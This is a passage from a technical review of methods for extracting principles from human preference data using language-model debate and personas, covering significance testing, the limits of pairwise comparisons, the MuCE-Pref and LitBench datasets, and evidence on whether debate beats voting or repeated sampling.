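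These margins apply to one constitution's score. When two methods predict the same comparisons, it is wasteful to treat their scores as independent, because some comparisons are easy for both methods and some are hard for both. A paired test looks only at the comparisons that one method got right and the other got wrong. If the first method alone was right on $b$ of them and the second alone on $c$, McNemar's test calculates

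$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and a value beyond about 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose two methods, compared on a single test set of 500, had the same scores and rate of disagreement as the model judge and the majority vote. Then $b$ would be 76 and $c$ would be 57, which gives $z \approx 1.65$. The margin on the 3.8-point difference would be about 4.5 points, compared with 6 without the pairing, so the test would not rule out chance. A 3.8-point gap would need about 700 comparisons to reach significance, and a two-point gap about 2,500. A few hundred comparisons are therefore too few to support a claim that debate adds two points.

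Pairing the scores by configuration also helps. The judge scored higher than the vote in 17 of the 18 configurations and tied in the other, so its advantage is hard to put down to luck, even though the overall intervals just overlap. Clifford and colleagues give these as 64.5% ± 2.0 for the judge and 60.7% ± 1.9 for the vote. The 18 results aren't fully independent, because six models share each dataset.

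None of these calculations accounts for variation between runs of the extraction. ICAI picks principles at random within clusters, and a debate can go differently each time, so a fair comparison also needs several runs of each method.

### Equal accuracy with different reasons

Larger samples reduce sampling error, but they cannot show which of two equally accurate constitutions contains the annotators' reasons. In an example from PRISM given by Clifford and colleagues, a constitution that DeepSeek v3.1 Chat extracted and applied reconstructed 65.7% of the 400 test choices, and one from GPT-4o-mini reconstructed 66.0%, a difference of one comparison. DeepSeek's list favours responses that express understanding of the user's concern, keep to a character's traits or focus on relationships. GPT-4o-mini's list favours responses that invite the user to elaborate, give advice on cash flow or suggest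 regular maintenance. A developer who read only the first list would get quite a different idea of what PRISM's participants wanted from one who read only the second.

The researchers picked this pair because the scores matched, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. The match also depends on the executor. With a majority vote as the executor, the lists scored 65.2% and 60.8%, which suggests that the judges made up for some of the difference between the lists.

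Constitutions can tie in two ways. They can be right about different comparisons and happen to reach the same total, which shows up when their individual predictions are compared. They are harder to tell apart when their principles lead to the same votes, as rules about length and informativeness often do. If P1 in the worked example is one of these rules, and the other replaces it with the same six votes, then coverage, principle accuracy and the accuracy of any executor that uses only the votes all stay the same, even though the substitution would matter a great deal to someone training a model.

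More data may eventually separate those two rules, but some reasons behind people's preferences cannot be recovered from any number of comparisons. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study people who care about how a decision rule behaves as a whole. Suppose a rule must give each of two goods to one of two people, and someone who wants equal shares has to say who should get the first. The answer depends on who gets the second. If the question leaves that open, the wish for equality supports both answers equally. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority is perfectly balanced in this way, a person who holds it answers such questions just like a person who does not, apart from how noisy the answers are, so even unlimited data cannot show how much the priority matters to them.

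In one example, a person puts nearly all the weight on equality and a little on favouring family. A standard learning method recovers only the preference for family, and the resulting rule gives everything to relatives.

The same could happen with a language model's responses. An annotator may want a model to be as critical of one political party as of another, but a comparison of two answers about one party cannot show whether the model is even-handed. A persona in a debate might suggest even-handedness, and the recorded choices might neither confirm nor refute it. The proof relies on exact symmetry, which Flanigan and Si demonstrate in very small cases. Less symmetrical priorities do affect the answers, although judging each comparison separately can lead to a wrong interpretation of the effect.

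### Choices that people would not repeat

Some recorded choices may be close to arbitrary, which limits how accurate reconstruction can be. Flanigan and Si distinguish conflict, where a person has strong reasons on both sides, from indifference, where they have no strong reason on either side. A forced choice records both as an ordinary preference. They examined interviews from an earlier study of kidney allocation, in which 20 people each talked through three comparisons. Eighteen showed signs of indecision at least once, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard.

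In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently people resolve dilemmas about how an AI system should behave. They gave 1,649 people in the United States ten dilemmas, presenting each one twice, with the options in reverse order the second time. On average, people made the same choice both times in 79.3% of cases. They took about nine seconds longer on the dilemmas where they changed their answer. Mitic and colleagues interpret the extra time as a sign of indifference rather than carelessness, but it is equally consistent with people feeling torn between the options.

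If annotators were this inconsistent about ordinary responses, even a perfect account of their preferences could not predict every label. Its accuracy would be at most about 79% if the inconsistency came only from comparisons where people chose at random, and about 88% if it was spread evenly over all comparisons. The dilemmas were deliberately hard, so the limit is probably higher for everyday requests. Even so, a constitution with 65% accuracy may be closer to the best achievable score than it looks, and a method that reached 95% on such data would more likely have fitted noise than identified better principles.

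### Coverage of reasons

Coverage of comparisons needs only the votes. Coverage of reasons asks how many of the annotators' actual reasons the constitution states:

$$\frac{\text{annotators' reasons that the constitution states}}{\text{all of the annotators' reasons}}$$

Suppose that interviews about the rice comparison, and others like it, confirmed all four reasons suggested earlier. A constitution with the single principle "select the more detailed response" might apply to every comparison but state at most one of the four reasons. A debate might produce ten principles, of which three state reasons the annotators had and seven state reasons nobody had in mind. Coverage of reasons would rise to 75%, but only 30% of the principles would reflect the annotators' reasons. Any study that reports coverage of reasons should also report this second percentage, because a method can raise coverage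 by writing more principles.

Both figures require evidence from people. *Beyond Preferences* shows why with an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset whose annotators explained their choices. A user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and both responses politely ask what it means. The annotator preferred the longer response, which named the two words it didn't understand. A model asked to explain the choice could reasonably suggest completeness or detail. But the annotator's explanation was about tone. The other response seemed a little snarky, and its request to rephrase "in English" seemed dismissive. A principle about detail would count as correct on this comparison but miss the annotator's reason.

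Other work from 2026 uses "coverage" in different senses. Mitic and colleagues use it for whether the models on the market offer the priorities that people want. They scored 23 models and their participants on safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity, and found that no model put helpfulness or autonomy first, although 37% of participants did. This measure uses evidence from people, but the researchers fixed the five values in advance, so the results could not include a sixth. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses the term for the share of variation among options that a set of named dimensions captures. Its 15 dimensions for language-model responses, including conciseness and structure, captured 6.2%. A low figure is not necessarily bad, since much of the remaining variation may be irrelevant to anyone's choice.

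The most direct way to learn people's reasons is to ask for them when they choose. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) instructed 16 annotators to read both reports in full, compare them on four dimensions, choose between them, and write down the dominant reason. This produces usable evidence for every comparison, but it records only one reason where there may have been several, and the four dimensions may influence what people write. Flanigan and Si propose a more open procedure but have not tested it. People would first describe how a rule should behave, then explain their answers as they gave them. The researchers would reinterpret earlier answers whenever a new priority came up.

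Another option is to show people the inferred reasons and ask whether they are right. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this in two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing films. After each choice, some participants could keep or remove the reasons the system had inferred. The researchers then used a paired test to compare predictions for the same person with and without this feedback. The feedback raised accuracy by 4.5 points on the dilemmas. It made no significant difference on films (−0.7 points), yet participants clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that used it. They may have recognised something true that didn't help to predict 20 choices between films, or they may simply have liked a description they had helped to write. A preference for a debated constitution over a single-pass one would be open to the same two explanations.

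## How debate is used to extract principles, and what it achieved

Principle extraction uses debate at the discoverer's stage, following the procedure that Du and colleagues used for arithmetic. The agents (model instances, each with its own prompt) exchange reasons or principles instead of numbers, which affects how to combine their final answers.

### From separate answers to one result

Suppose $N$ agents receive the same input $x$, and agent $i$ has a prompt $\pi_i$, which may assign it a persona. It writes a first answer alone. In each of $R$ rounds, it then reads everyone's latest answers and writes a new one:

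$$a_i^{(0)}=M(x,\pi_i),\qquad a_i^{(r)}=M\big(x,\pi_i,a_1^{(r-1)},\dots,a_N^{(r-1)}\big),\quad r=1,\dots,R$$

A rule $g$ selects or merges the final answers into one result, $g(a_1^{(R)},\dots,a_N^{(R)})$. The debate takes $N(R+1)$ model calls, plus any that $g$ needs. With $R=0$, the $N$ agents answer independently, and debate has to outperform this control to show that interaction helps.

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) describe a popular short story in which a tyrant queen wins over her opponents with absurdly good manners, and an unpopular one they struggled to follow because it had so many characters and shifts in point of view. Suppose these two stories form one comparison. A comedy-writer persona says the first story won because it is funnier, and an editor persona says the second lost because it is confusing. After reading the editor's answer, the comedy writer might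 add that the joke works because readers know at once who everyone is, and suggest "select the story whose surprise is easy to follow", a reason neither agent started with. But the comedy writer might instead accept the editor's point and stop mentioning humour.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a critique of language models in democratic discussion, gives each agent its persona in a system message, which the agent reads before the rest of its prompt. The message tells the agent to adopt the persona's viewpoint consistently and to express its positions as its own. To check the personas, another model reads each description and picks from a fixed list the five considerations that such a person would care about most. Each group of five agents then gets five different personas. The same check would be useful when extracting principles. If the other model infers the same priorities from the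 comedy writer's and the editor's descriptions, the debate has fewer viewpoints than personas.

The instructions for the debate can also affect which reasons come up. A debate prompt in *Plurals* (2024), a system for simulating discussions among models, shows each agent what it and the other agent have said so far. One version tells the agent to value stories and testimony, while another tells it to give more weight to rational arguments. Agents discussing the tyrant queen would probably talk more about how the story made them feel under the first version, and more about its plot under the second. Some of the difference between two constitutions could therefore come from the debate's instructions rather than the annotators. The first version also asks for 150-word answers, which leaves room for only a few reasons.

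A majority vote is a sensible choice of $g$ for arithmetic, where only one answer is right, but it can discard a correct reason when several apply. For example, readers may have liked the queen's story for both its humour and its clarity. If three of five agents finish by citing clarity and two by citing humour, the vote keeps only clarity. Merging all the agents' reasons would keep both, but it would also keep any reasons the personas made up. ICAI's later steps can remove a bad candidate but cannot restore a missing one, so merging seems the better choice for extraction.

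*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (2024) also stages debates about pairs of answers, but uses them to decide which answer is better. Advocates defend the two answers, a judge scores each defence on criteria such as relevance and accuracy, and a panel of jurors makes the final decision. The jurors have personas such as a retired professor of ethics or a social worker. In principle extraction, the dataset already records which answer was preferred, and researchers want the arguments themselves.

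### Three places for a debate

A debate can concern the reasons for one comparison, a group of candidate principles or a whole constitution, and the total number of model calls varies greatly between these options. The table assumes 1,000 comparisons and 100 clusters of candidate principles. Each debate has three agents and two rounds of revision, and takes nine calls.

| Subject of the debate | Number of debates | Model calls | What the agents read |
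|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one comparison | 1,000 | 9,000 | The request, both responses and possibly the choice |
| Candidate principles | 100 | 900 | Similar rules, possibly with example comparisons |
| A whole constitution | 1 | 9 | The complete list of principles |

ICAI's default generation step would take 2,000 calls on the same data.

Debating individual comparisons takes the most computation, but it lets the agents point to particular sentences in a response, and they may find a reason that a single explanation would have missed. However, they see only one comparison at a time, so they can still produce rules that are useless for other comparisons, such as the rule about hot sauce that Henneking and Beger found.

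A debate over candidate principles could fix that kind of rule. ICAI picks one principle at random from each cluster. Agents could instead discuss the whole cluster and agree on a wording such as "engages with the user's interests". One of them could also search the data for comparisons where the new wording favours the wrong response. This would take fairly little compute, but it would mostly improve the wording of reasons already found in the generation step.

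Agents that read a whole constitution can notice that two of its principles conflict, such as one for detail and one for brevity, and can write down which takes priority. But the constitution doesn't show which one the annotators cared about more, so the agents have to guess unless they also see comparisons where detail and brevity conflict.

In 2023, a forum user made an early proposal of this kind in response to OpenAI's call for ideas on how to steer AI democratically. The user asked a GPT model to list demographic, political and philosophical groups, pick five of the most common, and write a constitution from each group's perspective. It chose millennials, women, conservatives, liberals and environmentalists. The model then simulated a debate between two groups and merged their constitutions, a step the user planned to repeat until one constitution remained. The procedure used no preference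 data, since the model wrote the original constitutions from little more than the groups' names.

The proposal's author remarked that GPT did little beyond combining the groups' ideas, and hoped that more rounds of debate would help. In some ways the sample results are worse than a combination, because they omit some of those ideas. The conservatives' constitution called for limited government and free markets, but neither appears in the version merged with the liberals' constitution, even though the simulated conservatives had argued for limited government. The rule of law is in that merged version but missing from the constitution for four groups. Gender equality, the first goal in the women's constitution, is missing from the four-group constitution too. Nobody in the simulated debates argued against gender equality, so it may have been dropped only because each merged constitution had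 to fit in a short paragraph.

The order of the mergers also affects how much weight each group gets. The sample run stopped before merging in the environmentalists' constitution, which would have been combined with one that already represented four groups. If each merger gave equal weight to both sides, environmentalists would account for half of the final constitution and the other groups for an eighth each. A commenter objected that the viewpoints came from the model's training data and that the method should require more of its users. The author later considered letting voters replace individual debates and mergers with their own versions.

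*Can AI agents make law?* (2026) also had agents debate a whole constitution, though a legal one. The debate changed how much emphasis ideas from the agents' proposals received, but not how novel the final document was. Six agents voted by majority rule, and one persona, the Hegemon, was the largest source of disagreement. It cast 25.4% of its votes against provisions overall, but the rate ranged from 0% when a Mistral model played the role to about 94% with a model from Z.ai. Even when the Hegemon opposed nearly everything, its objections did not affect the final text, because one vote could not defeat a provision. Used to extract principles, the same rule would discard the annotators' actual reason if only one persona had found it.

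Other agents represent real people. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), agents negotiate a group policy on behalf of people who have stated their priorities as percentages. In some experiments, agents were told to argue for their person's exact numbers. In others, they were told to exaggerate, so that an agent whose person wanted 60% for a priority would demand 100% if the group's policy had it at 40%. If two agents split the difference, honest demands of 60% and 40% would give 50%, but raising the first demand to 100% would give 70%. The result would then depend partly on how hard each agent bargained. That may be tolerable when a group has to agree on a policy, but a constitution extracted from preferences is supposed to describe choices that people have already made.

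### Democratic ICAI

In Democratic ICAI, a method by Kingslin and colleagues, personas hold a structured debate about each comparison, producing several competing rationales. The method then derives principles from these rationales and uses the principles to predict preferences. According to the abstract, the personas debate only the rationales, not the principles, so a vague or overly specific principle could be fixed only when the method derives principles from the rationales.

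The abstract does not specify how many personas take part, how many rounds they debate, or whether they know which response won. The last detail is particularly important because a persona that knows the winner can explain the actual choice, but can also make up a reason for any choice. One test would be to give the personas some comparisons with the winner and loser swapped. If their rationales for the false choices were just as confident and detailed, the quality of the writing would be little evidence that a rationale is right, and the rationales would have to be judged by later tests against the labels.

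If the personas do not know which response people preferred, they have to argue about which is better, as the advocates in D3 do. The best off-the-shelf judge that Fein and colleagues tested in 2025 agreed with readers on 73% of story comparisons, so a debate among similar models might favour the wrong story in about a quarter of cases. If researchers discarded those cases, they would learn little about how people differ from the model. They could instead keep the arguments for the story that readers preferred, even when those arguments lost.

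"Competing rationales" could also mean two things. The personas may give different reasons for the same choice, such as humour and clarity in the queen's story, or some may argue for the chosen response and others for the rejected one. The second arrangement could produce an account of what the annotator gave up, which ICAI doesn't prompt for. If the losing story was funnier but harder to follow, the debate could suggest that readers value clarity more than humour. A list that recommends both leaves the judge to decide between them.

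Kingslin and colleagues use both language models and decision trees as judges, called executors earlier. A language model can read the principles directly, but a decision tree needs simpler input, presumably a vote for each principle as in the experiments by Clifford and colleagues. A small tree for comparing two stories might first check which is easier to follow. If there is no difference, it picks the more surprising story. Otherwise it picks the clearer story, unless the other is funnier. Anyone can follow these steps for a particular comparison, and the tree captures a trade-off that a flat list of principles does not.

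Small decision trees benefit little from long constitutions. A tree with at most three yes-or-no questions per comparison has at most seven questions in total, so it can use no more than seven principles, even if the debate produced 30. If debate improved prediction with such a tree, that would suggest it had produced better principles. An improvement only with a model judge could come from a longer list or from the model's own preferences. Separate results would therefore help, but the abstract combines them into one claim about average prediction.

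A tree can also apply a principle in reverse. If "select the more serious story" favours the losing story 70% of the time, a tree trained on the choices will learn to pick the less serious one. Its predictions may be good even though the principle alone is misleading about what readers like. Understanding the preferences therefore requires reading the tree along with the constitution.

### The two datasets

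The experiments use two collections of creative work, MuCE-Pref and LitBench. Both contain pairs of texts with one labelled the winner, but the labels did not come from asking people to choose between the two.

In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) built MuCE-Pref from psychological tests of creativity. People wrote the responses, and at least two raters scored each one. The researchers removed raters whose scores were uninformative, combined the remaining scores and converted them to a scale from 10 to 50. They then paired responses to the same prompt and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. One prompt asks for an original solution to a problem faced by Becky, a student who works part-time in a pizzeria. In one pair, the preferred solution scored 34 and the other 24.

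| Task in MuCE-Pref | Prompts | Pairs | Pairs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 5 | 10,865 | 2,173 |
| Research questions | 5 | 5,832 | 1,166 |
| Experiment design | 7 | 5,640 | 806 |
| Real-life creative problem solving | 8 | 5,601 | 700 |
| Hypothesis generation | 6 | 5,260 | 877 |
| Alternate uses of objects | 11 | 4,388 | 399 |
| Stories | 7 | 1,498 | 214 |
| Design solutions | 10 | 1,366 | 137 |
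| Metaphors | 51 | 675 | 13 |
| Malevolent problems | 21 | 424 | 20 |
| Question asking | 5 | 314 | 63 |
| Essays | 1 | 174 | 174 |
| Associations | 5 | 21 | 4 |
| Total | 142 | 42,058 | 296 |

To reduce noise, Ismayilzada and colleagues kept only responses on which all the raters agreed, dropped those scoring below 20, and required a five-point gap between the two responses in a pair. They acknowledge that requiring full agreement may hide real differences between raters. This is a considerable loss for a test of persona debate, because people's reasons are most likely to conflict on the responses where raters disagreed.

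The instructions to raters also limit what we can learn from a debate. The raters scored creativity, so we already know the broad reason for each preference, but not what they considered creative. A persona concerned with cost or safety might prefer one of Becky's options for a good reason that had nothing to do with the scores. In the malevolent problems, the preferred response may be the more inventive way to do harm. An ethically minded persona would probably argue for the other response, and its argument might be sound but would explain the label poorly.

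MuCE-Pref has few prompts for its size, which makes it harder to test principles. The Consequences task, in which people imagine the results of some unlikely event, has over 10,000 pairs but only five prompts. If the prompts had equal numbers of pairs, a principle that makes sense for only one prompt could apply to 20% of the task, enough to pass ICAI's threshold of 10%. One response can also appear in up to ten pairs, so a random split would put some of the same responses in both the training and test sets. A principle could then score well by describing a few responses that win many of their pairs. Holding out whole prompts would give a better test.

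MuCE-Pref includes scores for both responses in every pair. Adding them to ICAI's generation prompt, as Henneking and Beger did with ratings on another dataset, could improve single-pass extraction with little extra work. Researchers could try this before concluding that extraction needs a debate.

LitBench contains stories from r/WritingPrompts, a section of Reddit where users write fiction in response to prompts. The preferred story in each pair is the one with more upvotes. Fein and colleagues removed stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs where the difference was less than 25%. They also required the winner to be the newer story, because older posts have had more time to collect votes. This left a test set of 2,480 pairs from 2023 onwards and a training set of 43,827 pairs from earlier years.

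After these steps, the longer story still won in 65.25% of pairs, so Fein and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won about equally often. A principle that favours length should therefore do no better than chance on LitBench. This makes LitBench useful for testing extraction, because models cannot get credit for finding the most obvious bias. Ismayilzada and colleagues do not include a similar correction in their steps for building MuCE-Pref, so its labels may still favour longer stories.

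An upvote total combines the reactions of many readers, some of whom may have read only one of the two stories, so there may be no single reason why one story won. Humour may have won some readers and a surprising plot others, which is a good argument for trying several personas on LitBench. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs, they noticed that winning stories often had unexpected twists or surprising humour, while many losing stories felt dry or were hard to follow. Grammatical errors did not generally distinguish the losers. These are only impressions from a small sample, but researchers can compare them with an extracted constitution.

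Fein and colleagues also found that writing out reasoning can make models less accurate at judging stories. They trained one set of models to name the better story directly and another to write out reasoning first, using explanations from GPT-4.1 as examples. The best model that answered directly reached about 78% accuracy, but writing out the reasoning lowered accuracy to 72%. In a separate analysis of off-the-shelf judges, verdicts were correct more often when the explanation discussed the plot, while most other features of the explanations made little difference. Debate for principle extraction uses reasoning at an earlier stage, so it may not have the same problem.

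### What Kingslin and colleagues report

In the workshop abstract, Kingslin and colleagues make the fairly modest claim that, on creative-writing preferences, Democratic ICAI finds "deeper and more nuanced preference structure than ICAI alone". The June 2026 abstract names the two datasets and makes stronger claims, reporting better average prediction across tasks than "deliberative prompting and principle-based baselines", a more faithful preference structure, and constitutions that language-model annotators prefer. Neither abstract gives effect sizes, so readers can tell the direction of the reported improvement but not its size. The abstracts also omit results for individual tasks, model names and costs.

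A method can raise the average score and still do worse on some tasks, so the scores for each task matter here. The average also depends on how the researchers weight the tasks. Suppose they weighted all 13 MuCE-Pref tasks equally. A method that got three more of the 21 Associations pairs right would gain 14.3 points on that task. If it scored one point lower on each of the other twelve, its average would still rise by about 0.2 points, even though it made about 420 more mistakes on those tasks. The actual results may look nothing like this example.

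The comparisons with the baselines also test different things. The abstract does not define deliberative prompting, but the term suggests asking a model to weigh several considerations before it chooses. If that model has not seen any human choices, an improvement over it could simply show that learning from preference data helps. A comparison with ICAI is more relevant to debate, provided it meets the conditions for a fair test, including an equal number of model calls.

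Published scores on the two datasets suggest what a good result would be. On LitBench, a constitution would have to beat 73% to improve on the best off-the-shelf judge of 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 78% to beat the best trained reward models. Smaller open models scored only 56% to 60% without training on the data, so a score of 70% would be a large improvement for them but a decline for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On MuCE-Pref, the models that Ismayilzada and colleagues trained on the data ranked the preferred response higher in over 82% of validation pairs. Newer models may do better on both datasets even without principles.

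LitBench is large enough to detect fairly small improvements. If its 2,480 comparisons were independent, an accuracy of 73% would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points, and a paired test could be more precise. But the comparisons are not fully independent, because they contain only 3,543 different stories. Some are also exact repeats, which *EnGRICH* (2026), a study of reward models trained with human critiques, kept when it used the test set. Researchers who report a gain of one or two points should check that it remains when they remove the repeats.

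Language models' preference for the debated constitutions is weak evidence that the constitutions are faithful to the raters' reasons. The models can judge whether a list seems clear or complete, but they did not make the original choices and have no special knowledge of the reasons behind them. Fein and colleagues cite earlier findings that model judges favour long texts and respond more to style than to substance. Kingslin and colleagues describe their principles as clearer and "more comprehensive", and a comprehensive list may well be longer. Researchers could control for length by comparing lists with the same number of principles and roughly the same number of words. Better still, they could ask people who rated the responses which list described their reasons.

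The paper appeared at HCAIR, a workshop at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The workshop was non-archival, so researchers can submit the same work elsewhere. Its reviewers did not have to read appendices, so they may not have checked many of the details in the 40-page paper. The results should therefore count as early findings until another group reproduces them.

The results are also limited as evidence about other preferences because they come from creative work. A story can succeed for many reasons, so several personas can contribute something useful. When people compare two answers to a factual question, most may just prefer the correct one, and a debate could add reasons that nobody had. Developers who want to know why people prefer certain answers about medicine or politics would need to test those topics separately.

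## Whether arguing helps more than asking several times

A debate among three agents with two rounds of revision takes nine model calls, while a single explanation takes one. Nine separate explanations would also contain more reasons than a single explanation, so if a debate beats single-pass extraction, the extra calls may be why. The abstract for Democratic ICAI mentions no baseline that uses the same number of calls to generate separate explanations.

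### Asking again

Suppose readers preferred the story about the tyrant queen for its humour, and a model asked to explain the choice mentions humour with probability 0.2. If five calls are independent, the chance that at least one of them mentions it is

$$1-(1-0.2)^5 = 1-0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

With nine calls and no debate, the chance that at least one call mentions the principle is about 87%. One mention can be enough for principle extraction, because ICAI's later steps test each candidate against the labels. In arithmetic, the correct answer usually has to win a vote as well as appear.

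This calculation is optimistic because calls to the same model with the same prompt tend to produce the same reasons. The model may detect the humour easily in some stories and never in others, in which case further calls mostly repeat the first result. In each row below, a single call gives the reason in 20% of comparisons overall.

| Chance that one call states the reason | Correlation between calls | 1 call | 5 calls | 9 calls |
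|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for every comparison | 0 | 20% | 67% | 87% |
| 0.4 for half of them, 0 for the rest | 0.25 | 20% | 46% | 49% |
| 0.8 for a quarter of them, 0 for the rest | 0.75 | 20% | 25% | 25% |

In the last row, repeating the prompt is nearly useless. The model needs something that makes it identify humour in the other three quarters of the comparisons. Another agent's remark might do this, but so might a differently worded prompt, or giving the model a comedy-writer persona without showing it any other agent's answer.

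*One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) gives an example of correlated samples. In clinical prediction with Llama-3.1-70B, repeated sampling from one prompt used about ten times as many tokens as a single answer and barely improved on it. Methods that gave agents different roles made real gains with a similar number of tokens. On programming tasks, however, *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that repeated sampling consistently beat agent-based methods at a fixed budget. It also cites earlier work in which the chance of getting at least one correct answer kept growing with the number of samples, especially where a program could check the answers. For extracted principles, the preference labels provide only a partial check.

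### Why debate may change nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) makes the best-known argument that debate adds little. The paper models each agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After each round, the agent increases each answer's weight by the number of agents, including itself, that gave that answer.

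Suppose five identical agents each put a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so each is right with probability 60%. If three of them answer correctly, everyone's weights become 6 and 4, and the probability stays at 60%. If four are right it rises to 70%, and if only two are right it falls to 50%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, it is still 60%. In general, if an agent has total weight $S$, gives the right answer with probability $p$, and reads $n$ answers from agents with the same $p$, then

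$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{next}}]=\frac{pS+np}{S+n}=p$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. A single debate can make the agents more or less accurate, but on average it doesn't improve their accuracy.

A majority vote helps in this model. If the five agents vote before any debate, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. This falls to 66.7% if they debate for one round first, because they influence one another and become more likely to make the same mistake.

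The result requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, which is true when identical agents all read one another. This condition also holds for a single agent that rereads and revises its own answer, so the argument applies to self-critique as well as debate. Agents with different personas may start with different beliefs, but Choi and colleagues show that the group's combined belief can still be a martingale if every agent reads every other and all hold their beliefs equally firmly.

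### Voting against debate

Choi and colleagues tested the theory on seven benchmarks with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using five agents. The vote counted only the answers the agents gave before debating. The table gives accuracy averaged over the benchmarks. The debate figures are for the best of nine combinations of debate format and length.

| Model | One agent | Best debate | Majority vote |
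|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Much of the gap for Qwen comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and this debate format scored 76%. Debate was slightly ahead on the other six benchmarks (73.4% to 73.2%). For Llama, the vote was still ahead when arithmetic was excluded.

Part of debate's earlier reputation may come from how researchers extracted answers from the agents' responses. When Choi and colleagues scored Qwen on school mathematics with the extraction rules from Du and colleagues' original study, debate beat the vote by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Researchers comparing ways to extract principles could make the same mistake if one procedure produced principles in a format that the next step handled better.

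One of the seven benchmarks uses preferences. The agents read 300 pairs from HH-RLHF and picked the more helpful or harmless response. Accuracy was close to chance whether they voted or debated, and a small extra test with GPT-4 reached only about 56% either way. We can learn little about debate from a task on which every method nearly fails, and the agents were also predicting choices rather than explaining them.

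Debate with personas had mixed results against voting. With personas such as a doctor and a psychologist, debate beat voting on medical questions by 84.2% to 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. On school mathematics, voting beat the best persona debate by 93.7% to 89.0%. In the only open-ended test, agents summarised 30 news articles in three sentences each. Debate made little difference to the summaries' word overlap with reference summaries. This test has no voting baseline because voting on free text is not straightforward.

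### When agents can check what they read

In the theory, an agent gives right and wrong answers the same weight, regardless of which has the better argument. Choi and colleagues show how much this matters with a version of debate that would be impossible in practice, in which any agent that gives the correct answer keeps it from then on. Over five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. This suggests that in ordinary debate, agents often found right answers but then abandoned them or failed to persuade the others.

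Several replies weaken the assumption. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models so that their private criticism of a debate tends to favour the truth, which means their belief in the correct answer tends to rise. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), confidence has the same effect if agents are more confident when they are right, and more varied initial answers raise the chance of success before the debate begins. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the theory alongside a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat voting under different assumptions, including that some agents start with the correct answer.

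Agents extracting principles could have a similar advantage if they can see other recorded preferences. Suppose one agent proposes that readers like serious stories, and another finds that the more serious story lost 28 of 40 comparisons. The first agent now has a good reason to revise its answer, and the assumption of equal weight fails. But ICAI already tests candidate principles this way without a debate. Checking during the debate would help only if agents used the failures to write a better principle, such as "select the serious story when the prompt describes a tragedy".

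The labels cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict the same choices, as rules about length and informativeness often do. Agents can then rely only on what sounds plausible to them, and the model of neutral influence seems roughly accurate in this case.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves a related limit. If every agent has the same evidence, their messages cannot contain more information about the answer than that evidence does. Debate can still help a model use that evidence better, and so can more samples or longer reasoning. In the rice example, a food-safety persona may remind the model that storage times matter, but its prompt contains no information about what this annotator thought. Giving each agent different comparisons would avoid the limit in principle, though it may not help in practice. In a test where agents had different parts of the evidence, debate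 did worse than a control with mismatched messages, and worse than random guessing among four options.

The theory also models belief in one correct answer, whereas a preference may have several reasons. For principle extraction, it matters more whether the group states each reason at least once. The theory does not rule out an agent combining two remarks into a reason that neither agent started with. But debate can also make correct answers disappear, so researchers should keep the explanations from before the debate as candidates.

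### Tests at equal cost

Counting calls understates the cost of debate because agents also read one another's answers. Suppose $K$ agents each write $T$ times, counting the first answer, and $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in an ordinary call. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, a debate in which agents read only the others' latest answers costs as much as

$$k = KT+(T-1)K(K-1)r$$

independent calls. For three agents that write three times, with a 1,500-token prompt and 300-token explanations, this is $9 + 12/6 = 11$. If the agents also reread their own last answers, it is 12.

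Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies of multi-agent systems. The systems beat a single answer in 123 results, but in 53 of those they did not beat repeated sampling. Averaged across the studies, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower than baselines that used repeated sampling or a matched budget. Only one study's average favoured the multi-agent systems.

The most useful test for persona debate is in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026). It compares three agents debating for three rounds with nine independent samples, using 23 small open-weight models on five tasks.

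| Task | One agent | Debate | Nine samples | Persona debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| Academic questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| Biographies, share of checkable claims supported | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 | 51.8 |

Debate clearly beat one agent on three tasks, but it never clearly beat taking nine samples, and it used 3.4 times as many tokens. It fell furthest behind on biographies, the only open-ended task.

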